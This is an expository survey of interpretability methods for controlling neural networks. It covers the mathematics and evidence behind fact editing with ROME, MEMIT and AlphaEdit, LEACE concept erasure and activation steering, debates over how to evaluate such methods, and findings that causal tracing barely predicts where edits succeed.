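# Practical control of neural networks through interpretability: editing, steering, erasure, compression and robustness

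## What practical control means and how it is tested

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside neural networks. People choose a network's design and training data, but an automatic procedure sets its internal numbers. A large model has billions of these numbers, and nobody can simply read them as rules. Interpretability researchers try to explain, at least partly, what the numbers do. Practical control means using such an explanation to intervene inside a network and change its behaviour in a way that someone could have specified beforehand.

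People disagree, even within the field, about whether interpretability can provide practical control. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this subject, at least one reviewer complained that the paper offered too little to act on.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the research concerns language models called transformers. A transformer's weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they differ between inputs. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an output and adds that output back to it, so the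 vector at any point is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. Attention heads carry information from one token to another: in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a head at the last word can fetch something from the position of "Tower". MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on each token separately. In its basic form an MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector x by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Neuron by neuron, that comes to

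MLP(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + …

where each k is a row of the first matrix and each v is the matching column of the second. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 to read this sum as a memory. Each k is a key, which responds when the incoming vector resembles some pattern, and the matching v is the value that the layer then writes into the residual stream. If that is right, some of the values hold the material that makes the model answer "Paris", and a person who found them could change the answer. Orgad and colleagues credit this view with pointing later researchers towards model editing, although the 2021 work itself recommended no particular action.

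Single neurons seldom match single concepts, so researchers more often work with directions, which are vectors in activation space that they take to represent a concept or behaviour. One way to find a direction that takes little computation is to record activations on texts with and without some property, then subtract one average from the other. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Accuracy must also be interpreted carefully, because a simple probe can do better than chance at reading the sentiment of film reviews from a network with random weights.

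Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require anyone to name the property in advance. It is a second network trained to approximate an activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where almost all the coefficients a are zero for any given input. Each feature has a direction d, and people can label many features by reading the texts on which they are active.

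Localisation means finding which components cause a given behaviour, and the usual technique is to swap activations between runs. A researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and stores the activations, then runs it on the same sentence about the Colosseum, where the answer is Rome. During the second run, the researcher replaces one activation, at one layer and one token, with the stored one from the first run. If this makes "Paris" more likely, the activation at that position carries information that affects the answer. Repeating the swap at every layer and token produces a map of where such information is found.

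### Changing the network

Model editing changes selected weights so that a network gives a new answer about a fact while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Sequential editing makes several such changes to the same model, one after another. Steering alters activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. Anthropic describes its version as adding a constant to the residual stream along a feature's direction d, so that the activation h becomes h + αd, where α sets the strength. Concept erasure removes information about a concept from activations or weights, and a recovery test then checks how much of it comes back after further training or other probing. Compression makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it (pruning) or storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantisation). Robustness is the ability to keep behaving properly when someone has planted a flaw in the model,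 or under distribution shift, when inputs differ from those used to build the method. Continual learning is training that continues after the first round, with a constant risk of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

People can also pursue these aims without interpretability, by writing a better prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, saves computing resources by training small low-rank additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves. These methods are the baselines, and a method that requires analyzing the network's internals has to improve on them enough to justify the extra work.

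### What counts as success

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued in a series of posts in 2023 that interpretability researchers too often judge an explanation by whether it looks right. Suppose a picture of what activates a neuron in an image classifier looks like a dog. The idea that the neuron detects dogs is still only a hypothesis, and a few dog photographs that activate it are weak evidence. Casper was interested only once the researcher deleted the neuron and ran another experiment. He accepted three kinds of demonstration: predicting how a model will handle interesting new inputs, using the explanation to guide edits, and replacing the model with a simpler one that researchers have reverse-engineered from it.

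Replacing part of a model with code that implements an explanation of it is a demanding test. The participants in the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* consider this test for induction heads, attention heads that supposedly continue repeated patterns by predicting B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. They guess that a few lines of Python doing only this would recover 10 to 20% of what such a head contributes to predicting text. The best case they can name is a head in GPT-2 Small that seems to suppress copying. A loose description of its job accounts for 77% of its effect, and a more specific one for 30 to 40%. One participant adds that high percentages can mislead, because most of any model's score comes from easy regularities of language. By a rough estimate in the dialogue, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98% of its performance describes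 something no better than GPT-3.5. Another participant replies that explaining the important part of a mechanism may be enough to be useful. For editing or steering, that is surely right in principle, but the evidence must then come from the results of the intervention.

For results meant to change a model's output, Orgad and colleagues want comparison with standard methods. They call comparing interpretability methods only with each other "grading on a curve". A study of SAE steering, for example, should test whether it improves refusals more than a targeted prompt or a small LoRA does. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often won. They also want evidence that the explanation identifies real causes. If someone claims to have found the part of a model that compares two items while sorting a list, intervening on that part should swap two chosen items in the output.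 The finding should generalise to new random seeds, reworded inputs, and other architectures and sizes without a fresh search each time. The intervention should also be specific, with no side effects beyond the intended change. Intervening on a neuron that controls the sentiment of a review should change the tone but not the facts or the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks.

In practice, an intervention can meet some of these criteria and fail others. It can act on a real cause of the behavior and still be less effective than a one-line prompt, or it can be more effective than the prompt but make the model worse at arithmetic.

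A researcher can also meet all of them without much understanding, by trying forty layers and ten strengths and reporting the combination that worked. So it is worth also testing whether anyone can predict, before the intervention, how large its effect will be and what else will change. This is more demanding than Casper's prediction of behaviour on new inputs, because it requires predicting the result of changing the model. Fazl Barez's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), a working paper from Oxford, proposes something similar, "human-in-the-loop intervention with predicted side effects", which is still a plan. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests a related task, predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Nobody who edits a deployed model can check every question its users might ask, but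 a good forecast of side effects helps the editor decide which ones to check.

### Ten predictions about one paper

Casper applied his own standard in May 2024, when Anthropic was about to publish a paper on SAEs. On 5 May he listed ten things the next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a prediction-market page, contains the list. The paper turned out to apply SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. After it was published, Casper, posting as scasper (2024), marked it in *EIS XIII* as follows.

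| | What the paper might do | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people judge whether SAE features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Turn hand-picked features up or down while the model runs | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | Give a hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tune through the SAE and beat baselines such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| 5 | Show that running the SAE strips out unforeseen harmful abilities | 20% | No |
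| 6 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| 7 | Find and fix a new bug that was absent from that data | 5% | No |
| 8 | Detect anomalies, such as attacks on the model, from the SAE's reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| 9 | Train the model against disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| 10 | Make arbitrary edits, not chosen by looking at the SAE first | 5% | No |

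Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it did not, where p was the probability he had assigned to it. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. The score deserves less weight than it might seem to, because it is only the three items achieved minus the 3.74 expected, and chance alone would typically move the total by about one if the ten outcomes were independent. Which items failed matters more than the total. The paper gave demonstrations on examples that its researchers had picked, but by Casper's count it gave no case in which SAEs did a useful job better than another technique.

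In a comment on the post, Zack Davis asked whether the paper's steering examples didn't already count as a practical task, and suggested that steering with features nobody had chosen in advance might avoid some failures of training on human feedback. Casper replied that the experiments were good but had two gaps. First, they did not fix their targets beforehand. A better experiment would start with a predetermined list of edits, such as those in Kevin Meng and colleagues' 2022 model-editing work, and try to make them with SAEs. Second, they had no baseline, although many other techniques can make specific changes to a model. He conceded that a fair comparison would be awkward because an SAE requires a lot of computation before the first edit, but he did not think this excused leaving the comparison out.

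Other commenters were divided. Chris Leong thought the criticism was too strong. He argued that it matters a good deal whether a method still works on large models, and that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment. Aaron Scher sided more with Casper. He noted that the only comparison with other methods was a short one in an appendix, and that nobody had checked whether suppressing a "sycophancy" feature changed the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark. Ryan Greenblatt called the work useful but overrated. Casper had also accused Anthropic of overselling its results so much that a policy memo treated the opacity of AI models as a solved problem. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda blamed the investment firm behind the memo for that claim, and Casper accepted their points as "basically fair".

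A year later, the Manifold market resolved to "no" on whether at least eight of the ten had happened by then on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. This is weak evidence, because the market's creator presumed the answer and gave others a few days to argue otherwise.

### The case for curiosity

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, disputes the assumption behind this work that interpretability should be judged by its usefulness. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which the DeepMind team announced its turn from complete reverse-engineering to concrete problems. Bau argues by analogy with the telescope. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano ground lenses for spectacles. When Galileo built a telescope in 1609, the Venetian senators valued it for spotting ships. He then pointed it at the sky,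 where there was no practical reason to look, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau sees AI as a second example of thinking, besides the human one, and argues that researchers should study it even when they have no application in view.

A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long wrestled with whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the passage, writing that some questions are more important than others. Another problem with the analogy is that people remember the curiosity that paid off. A commenter on the DeepMind post drew the same kind of analogy with Newton and Darwin, neither of whom could have predicted how his theory would change the world. Someone replied that most progress comes in small practical steps.

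In their reply to Bau, Orgad and colleagues agree with most of what he says. They want the field to keep track of what its findings let people do, but they do not ask every project to be useful immediately. Their better argument is that application tests whether a finding is true, because a finding that supports a working intervention is less likely to be an artefact of the method that produced it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, falls somewhere between the two positions. He cites real gains, such as better alternatives to the transformer that grew out of the discovery of induction heads, and he wants more deep theory, but he also wrote in August 2025 that he had no success story in AI safety to offer.

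This disagreement is narrower than it looks. Bau lists the 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, on locating and editing facts in GPT models, as an example of science for its own sake, while Orgad and colleagues list it as an example of validated practical work. Bau's argument is about what researchers should study and what funders should pay for, not whether a given tool controls a given model. Anyone who claims that a tool does control a model still needs to provide the comparisons, whatever the motive for the research.

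The evidence for such claims takes several forms, each with limits. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but someone still has to find out whether a real network meets them. Comparing a method with prompting, fine-tuning or standard compression shows whether it is worth the extra effort on the tasks tested. A better prompt may later reverse the result, and a win does not establish that the explanation behind the method is true. Stress tests, such as thousands of successive edits or determined attempts to recover erased knowledge, can prove that a method fails, but passing them does not rule out failure under tests nobody has tried. Experiments with continued training show whether a change lasts, but only for the data and number of steps tested. Forecasting tests come closest to the ordinary meaning of control, provided that the forecaster commits to an answer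 before seeing the result, though accuracy on one model may not carry over to another. Reports from developers and auditors show that people found a method worth using under real constraints, but they rarely include a comparison group, and the company reporting the success often also built the model.

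## What mathematics guarantees about editing, erasure and steering

Several methods for editing facts, erasing concepts and steering come with mathematical proofs. The proofs are short because each covers a linear operation, such as multiplying a vector by one weight matrix or reading a property from activations with a linear classifier. They do not cover a transformer's attention, normalisation and nonlinear functions. The derivations show where each guarantee stops applying.

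### Editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME changes only W, the second matrix of one MLP layer. They chose the layer by causal tracing, a form of localisation. Like Geva and colleagues, they treat the layer as a memory, but their key k is the whole vector of neuron activations that enters W when the model reads the last token of a subject, such as "Space Needle". The corresponding value is Wk.

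Suppose an editor wants the key k\* to produce a new value v\*. Infinitely many matrices would do this, and ROME selects the one that disturbs the stored keys least. Let the columns of K be the stored keys, let Δ be the change to W, and let r = v\* − Wk\* be the gap between the new value and the old one. The problem is to

minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to Δk\* = r,

where ‖ΔK‖² is the total squared change in the stored values. Write C for KKᵀ, which is the covariance of the keys, up to scaling, if nobody subtracts their mean. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the best Δ satisfies ΔC = λk\*ᵀ for some vector λ. If C has an inverse, Δ = λk\*ᵀC⁻¹. Multiplying by k\* must give r, which fixes λ, and the edited matrix is

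W′ = W + r k\*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. Meng and colleagues derive its formula by assuming that training had already made W the best least-squares fit to its stored pairs. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) derives the same formula without that assumption, from the goal used above of keeping the layer's existing outputs.

A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). Then r = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as required, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1). But the nearby key (0.8, 0.6), which the original matrix left unchanged, now goes to (0, 1.4).

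The edit changes the output for any key k by r times the fraction k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), which is 0.8 for the key (0.8, 0.6). That key is 0.8 times the edited key plus 0.6 times (0, 1), so by linearity its output must be the same combination of their outputs.

The matrix C lets the editor choose which keys to protect, but protecting some keys can disturb others more. Suppose that keys like u = (0.8, 0.6) are common in the stored sample, so that C is the identity plus 9uuᵀ. The output for u then moves by only 19% of r. However, the output for (0, 1), which did not move in the first version, now moves to about (1.02, −0.02), a larger shift than that of u in the first version. ROME's formula guarantees the smallest total disturbance over the sample, but not a small disturbance for any particular key.

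Real MLP layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to keep keys apart. Meng and colleagues tested single edits with questions about neighbouring subjects that shared the edited subject's original answer. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one on 78.1% of these questions. After a ROME edit, it did so on 75.4%, compared with 40.4% after fine-tuning one layer on the new fact. On the larger GPT-J, ROME lowered the figure from 83.0% to 78.9%. Some of the spillover that is mathematically possible therefore occurs, but it is modest for single edits.

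Some spillover is also necessary. The key for "Space Needle" depends on the words before it, so Meng and colleagues compute k\* by averaging the key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. The key in a new sentence will differ a little from this average, and the edit works there only because it also changes the output for nearby keys. In the formula, a reworded question about the Space Needle differs from a question about a similar tower only in how close its key is to k\*.

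The proof also does not cover the choice of v\*. Meng and colleagues find it by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output until the model predicts the new answer while its completions of "Space Needle is a" stay roughly the same. The equation W′k\* = v\* then holds exactly, but the link between v\* and the new answer comes from a search on some example prompts.

### Editing many facts at once

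Meng and several of the same colleagues extended the method to batches of facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), from which the method takes the name MEMIT. Put the keys to edit in the columns of K₁ and the gaps between new and old values in the columns of R. MEMIT drops the requirement that every edit succeed exactly and minimises the sum of two errors,

‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖ΔK₁ − R‖²,

where K₀ holds the keys to preserve. Setting the derivative to zero gives

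Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Nobody can list every association a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ by averaging kkᵀ over a sample of text and multiplying by a weight, typically 15,000. A larger weight preserves old associations better but makes new ones weaker. For a single fact, the solution is ROME's change multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*. In the two-dimensional example, s is 1, so the edit makes only half of ROME's change, and the output for (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5).

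*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT both aim to preserve old outputs and store new ones, but of the two, only ROME makes storing a strict condition. The paper also introduces EMMET, a batch method with strict conditions. When keys are similar, strict conditions can force large changes to other outputs. If the output for key (1, 0) must change by r while the output for (1, 0.01) must stay the same, the output for (0, 1) has to change by −100r. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) attributes MEMIT's softer objective to this kind of conflict or to severe damage to the model.

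MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It sets a target for the residual stream at the last of these layers, then edits them from the lowest up, with each layer supplying an equal share of the remaining gap. Changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next, so Meng and colleagues rerun the model and collect new activations after every step. The formula is optimal for each layer given those activations, but there is no proof that it is optimal for the six layers together.

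### AlphaEdit and its empty null space

MEMIT trades new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, set out to remove the trade by allowing only changes that have no effect on the preserved keys. The null space here is the set of directions perpendicular to every key in K₀. They take the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero, put them in the columns of a matrix U, and form the projection P = UUᵀ. Then PK₀ = 0, and for any change Δ at all,

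(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The preserved outputs stay exactly as they were. The editor can now drop the preservation term and fit the new facts, with a penalty on the size of the change and another on disturbing the keys K_p of earlier edits. The resulting update is

RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

Protecting keys still limits what the editor can write. To protect u = (0.8, 0.6) in the two-dimensional example, P must keep only the perpendicular direction (0.6, −0.8). The key (1, 0) lies mostly along u, so the formula moves its output only 26% of the way to the target. If the preserved keys span the whole space, P is zero and no edit is possible.

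In real layers, the keys in K₀ seem to span every dimension. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the number of dimensions. They mention in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so they keep every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is below 0.01. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) concludes that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so its true null space contains only the zero vector. ROME's formula needs this covariance to be invertible, but an invertible covariance leaves AlphaEdit no null-space directions to write in.

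A weaker guarantee still holds with the cut-off. The total squared disturbance to the sampled keys is at most 0.01 times the squared size of the projected change, so a small edit causes only a small disturbance. But the bound loosens as edits accumulate and the total change grows. Liu and colleagues measured the disturbance over 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. It kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no null-space guarantee. Their fix puts the penalty for disturbing K₀ back into the objective, so the editor must again balance preserving old facts against storing new ones. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that AlphaEdit computes the null space once from a fixed sample, so even an exact null space would protect only the sampled knowledge.

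### Erasing a concept from linear readers

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves the central theorem on concept erasure. Let X be an activation vector that varies from text to text, and let Z be a label for the concept, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A linear predictor computes b + w·X. The theorem states that every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The zero-covariance condition is equivalent to the average activation being the same with the concept as without it.

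One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear predictor's average convex loss within each group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. If the two groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average prediction, so always guessing that average does at least as well as the predictor. For the other half, suppose the average activations differ. A small step in w from the best constant guess along the difference then reduces the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers, so no constant guess is optimal.

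LEACE achieves zero covariance with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by average squared distance. Let μ be the average of X and Σ its covariance matrix. Let S = Σ^(−1/2), the matrix that rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, and let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the columns of SΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ is the covariance between X and Z. The eraser is

r(x) = x − S⁻¹QS(x − μ),

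with a pseudo-inverse if Σ has no inverse. For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE removes at most one direction in the rescaled space, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) observes. If δ is the difference between the two group averages, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

This has the same form as ROME's update, a fixed vector multiplied by a measure of similarity that accounts for the covariance.

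Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (z + n, n), where z is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, both equally likely, and n is unrelated noise with variance 1. Deleting the direction between the average activations with and without the concept gives (0, n), which removes the noise in the first coordinate along with the concept. LEACE gives (n, n), because it uses the second coordinate to work out how much of the first is noise and subtracts only the rest, z.

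That example is favourable to LEACE. In a less favourable one, the data are four equally likely points, with the concept present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the data's covariance with the concept is zero, the theorem applies, and LEACE leaves the data unchanged. But an MLP layer could still extract the concept with two neurons, one computing max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the other max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their sum is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so a later linear classifier could detect it.

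The same four points show why the theorem's restriction to convex losses matters. The rule "present if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1", which is linear up to its threshold, is right on three of the four points, whereas a constant guess is right on two. The theorem allows this because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a related point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a positive case above a negative one. If the scores are 1, 1, 1 and −3 with the concept present and always 0 without it, both averages are 0, but the positive case ranks higher three times in four, giving an AUROC of 0.75.

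Belrose and colleagues also tested how erasure affects a downstream classifier. They erased gender from the representations that BERT, an older language model, computes for short biographies. Logistic regression could then recover gender no better than chance. The gap between men and women in the rate of correctly recognised professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased data, the gap rose back to 0.158. The guarantee does not rule this out, because it equalises the averages for men and women overall, while the gap compares men and women within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise distinguishes the overall condition from one that must hold within each group of a task.

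A model's next layer can also turn a hidden pattern like the four points back into a linear one. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at the first layer, passes the changed activations on, fits a new eraser for the second layer, and so on. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL, an earlier method that also achieves zero covariance with suitable settings, raised the error to 3.24, so two methods with the same guarantee did very different amounts of damage. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69, which indicates that losing dimensions alone did not cause the damage.

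Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent all nonlinear recovery of an erased concept without destroying other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. Recovery tests are needed to find out how much this matters for knowledge in real models.

### Steering as a change of weights

The most common form of steering, which adds the same vector at every token and for every input, is equivalent to editing a bias. This follows from the additive structure of the residual stream, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out. An MLP layer's output is a matrix product plus, in many models, a bias b, a vector that does not depend on the input. Adding a steering vector αd to the stream just after this layer therefore gives exactly the same result as replacing b with b + αd. If the layer has no bias, adding one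 equal to αd has the same effect. No fixed bias can reproduce steering that is applied only after a certain word, or only when a probe detects a certain topic.

A ROME edit scales the vector it adds by the current key's similarity to one chosen key, whereas steering adds its full vector whatever the key is, so spillover is part of its design. Constant steering is equivalent to changing a bias. If unrestricted training finds the best bias, that bias will therefore do at least as well as any constant steering vector on the training objective, though not necessarily on new inputs.

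An engineer can remove a direction by editing the weights instead of intervening while the model runs. If d has length 1, removing it turns an activation h into (I − ddᵀ)h. Since h is a sum, projecting it gives the same result as projecting each of its terms. The engineer can therefore multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by I − ddᵀ, including the token embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers, and project the biases in the same way. If d is the first coordinate axis, this sets to zero the part of each matrix that writes to the first coordinate. The weight edit and the runtime intervention are identical when the intervention removes d after every write. They differ if the intervention removes d at only one layer, because later layers can write it back. They can also differ in models that normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream.

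Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) accordingly define steering to include changes to activations or to weights in their survey of such methods, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They note that the early methods relied on the assumption that models represent concepts as linear directions. The two equalities above hold whether or not this is true. They also hold for a random vector, so they provide no evidence that d represents honesty or anything else.

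### Why small steps mislead about large ones

To predict what steering will do, it is natural to use the gradient. If f(h) is the quantity of interest, such as the probability of an answer, and g is its gradient at h, then for a small strength α,

f(h + αd) ≈ f(h) + α g·d.

If f is smooth along the path, the error is at most ½Mα², where M is the largest second derivative along it, so doubling the strength α can quadruple the error.

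Suppose a model gives each of two answers a 50% probability, and each unit of steering adds 1 to the log-odds of the first. At strength 1, the gradient estimate of the first answer's probability is 75%, close to the true 73%. At strength 4, the estimate is an impossible 150%, while the true value is 98%. The gradient can also underestimate the effect of steering, as with a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs. If the neuron's input is −2 and steering adds 0.5 per unit, the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero at every strength, but the neuron switches on above strength 4.

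Normalisation matters more for side effects. Most transformers rescale the residual stream vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. If the steering direction d is perpendicular to the activation h, and the strength α is measured in multiples of h's length, rescaling shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + α²) of its former size. That is 99.5% at strength 0.1, 71% at strength 1 and 10% at strength 10. The slope of this curve at α = 0 is zero, so a first-order estimate predicts no loss of the original content at any strength. The estimate can therefore be right about the intended effect and still miss the shrinking of everything else in the activation.

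### From one layer to the model's answers

A guarantee about a layer extends to behaviour in one case. If an edit leaves the outputs for every key in a text exactly unchanged at every edited layer, the rest of the network receives the same input as before and must give the same answer. This makes AlphaEdit's theorem attractive, and it is why the theorem's failure to hold exactly matters. The guarantee does not cover even small changes. If each of 30 later layers could stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the worst-case bound on the final difference would be about 190,000 times the original one. The actual growth may be far smaller, but that has to be established by measurement.

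The objectives also omit much of what a person means by changing a fact, because they contain keys and values for chosen subjects but no term for what follows logically from the new fact. Meng and colleagues point out that even the reverse statement needs its own edit, since changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Someone who uses ROME to change the Space Needle's location to Paris in a model can prove that one layer produces the intended vector for the averaged key. Whether the model also names the right country and river depends on what later layers do with that vector, and the only way to find out is to prompt the model.

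## Does locating a fact in a network help to change it?

ROME and MEMIT use formulas to calculate the best change to a layer, but someone must first choose the layer. Meng and colleagues chose it by causal tracing, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to recalling a fact. This method of choosing assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the network stores it.

### Causal tracing

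Causal tracing is a version of the activation swap described earlier, with noise instead of a second subject. Meng and colleagues first run the model normally on a prompt about the Space Needle and store every activation. In the second run, they add random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the start of the computation. The noise obscures the subject, so the model usually gives a wrong answer. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one stored activation, and they repeat this for every layer and token.

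*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the run with noise. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.400, that activation's effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the probability lost to the noise.

Meng and colleagues averaged such effects over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

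They then restored early activations while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, whereas restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed caused no similar drop. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject when the model processes its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This fits Geva's interpretation of MLP layers as memories, and it identifies which matrices to edit.

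As a check, they made ROME edits at different layers and tokens. The edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they generalised best to reworded prompts around layer 18, within the range tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues also used tracing to choose MEMIT's layers in GPT-J. But the tracing results and the layer comparison were averages over many facts, so they could not show whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit it.

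### Tracing and edit success, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many did not seem to be in layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT edits usually succeed. For some, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect at each layer by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. Separately, they edited the fact at each of nine layers and computed a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. For example, raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.80 scores about 0.80. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, layers with large tracing effects should have high rewrite scores.

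They did not. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regressions to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's scores, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must come from the last layer's lower scores. With so many scores near the maximum, little variation was left to predict from tracing, which is a good reason to look at other kinds of edit and other measures of success.

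Hase and colleagues tested five editing problems. Error injection, the usual one, replaces the true answer with a false one. Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when noise was added to the subject. Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, and fact amplification raises it. Fact forcing trains the model to give the true answer even when noise is added to the subject. They tried each problem with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five, under a limit on how far each weight could move. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of variance that the layer alone explained, and the second is how much tracing added.

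| Editing problem | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 |

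Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variance, even where the layer left most of it unexplained. The gain was at most 0.3 points for erasure, where tracing might have been expected to help most because removing a fact seems to require finding it.

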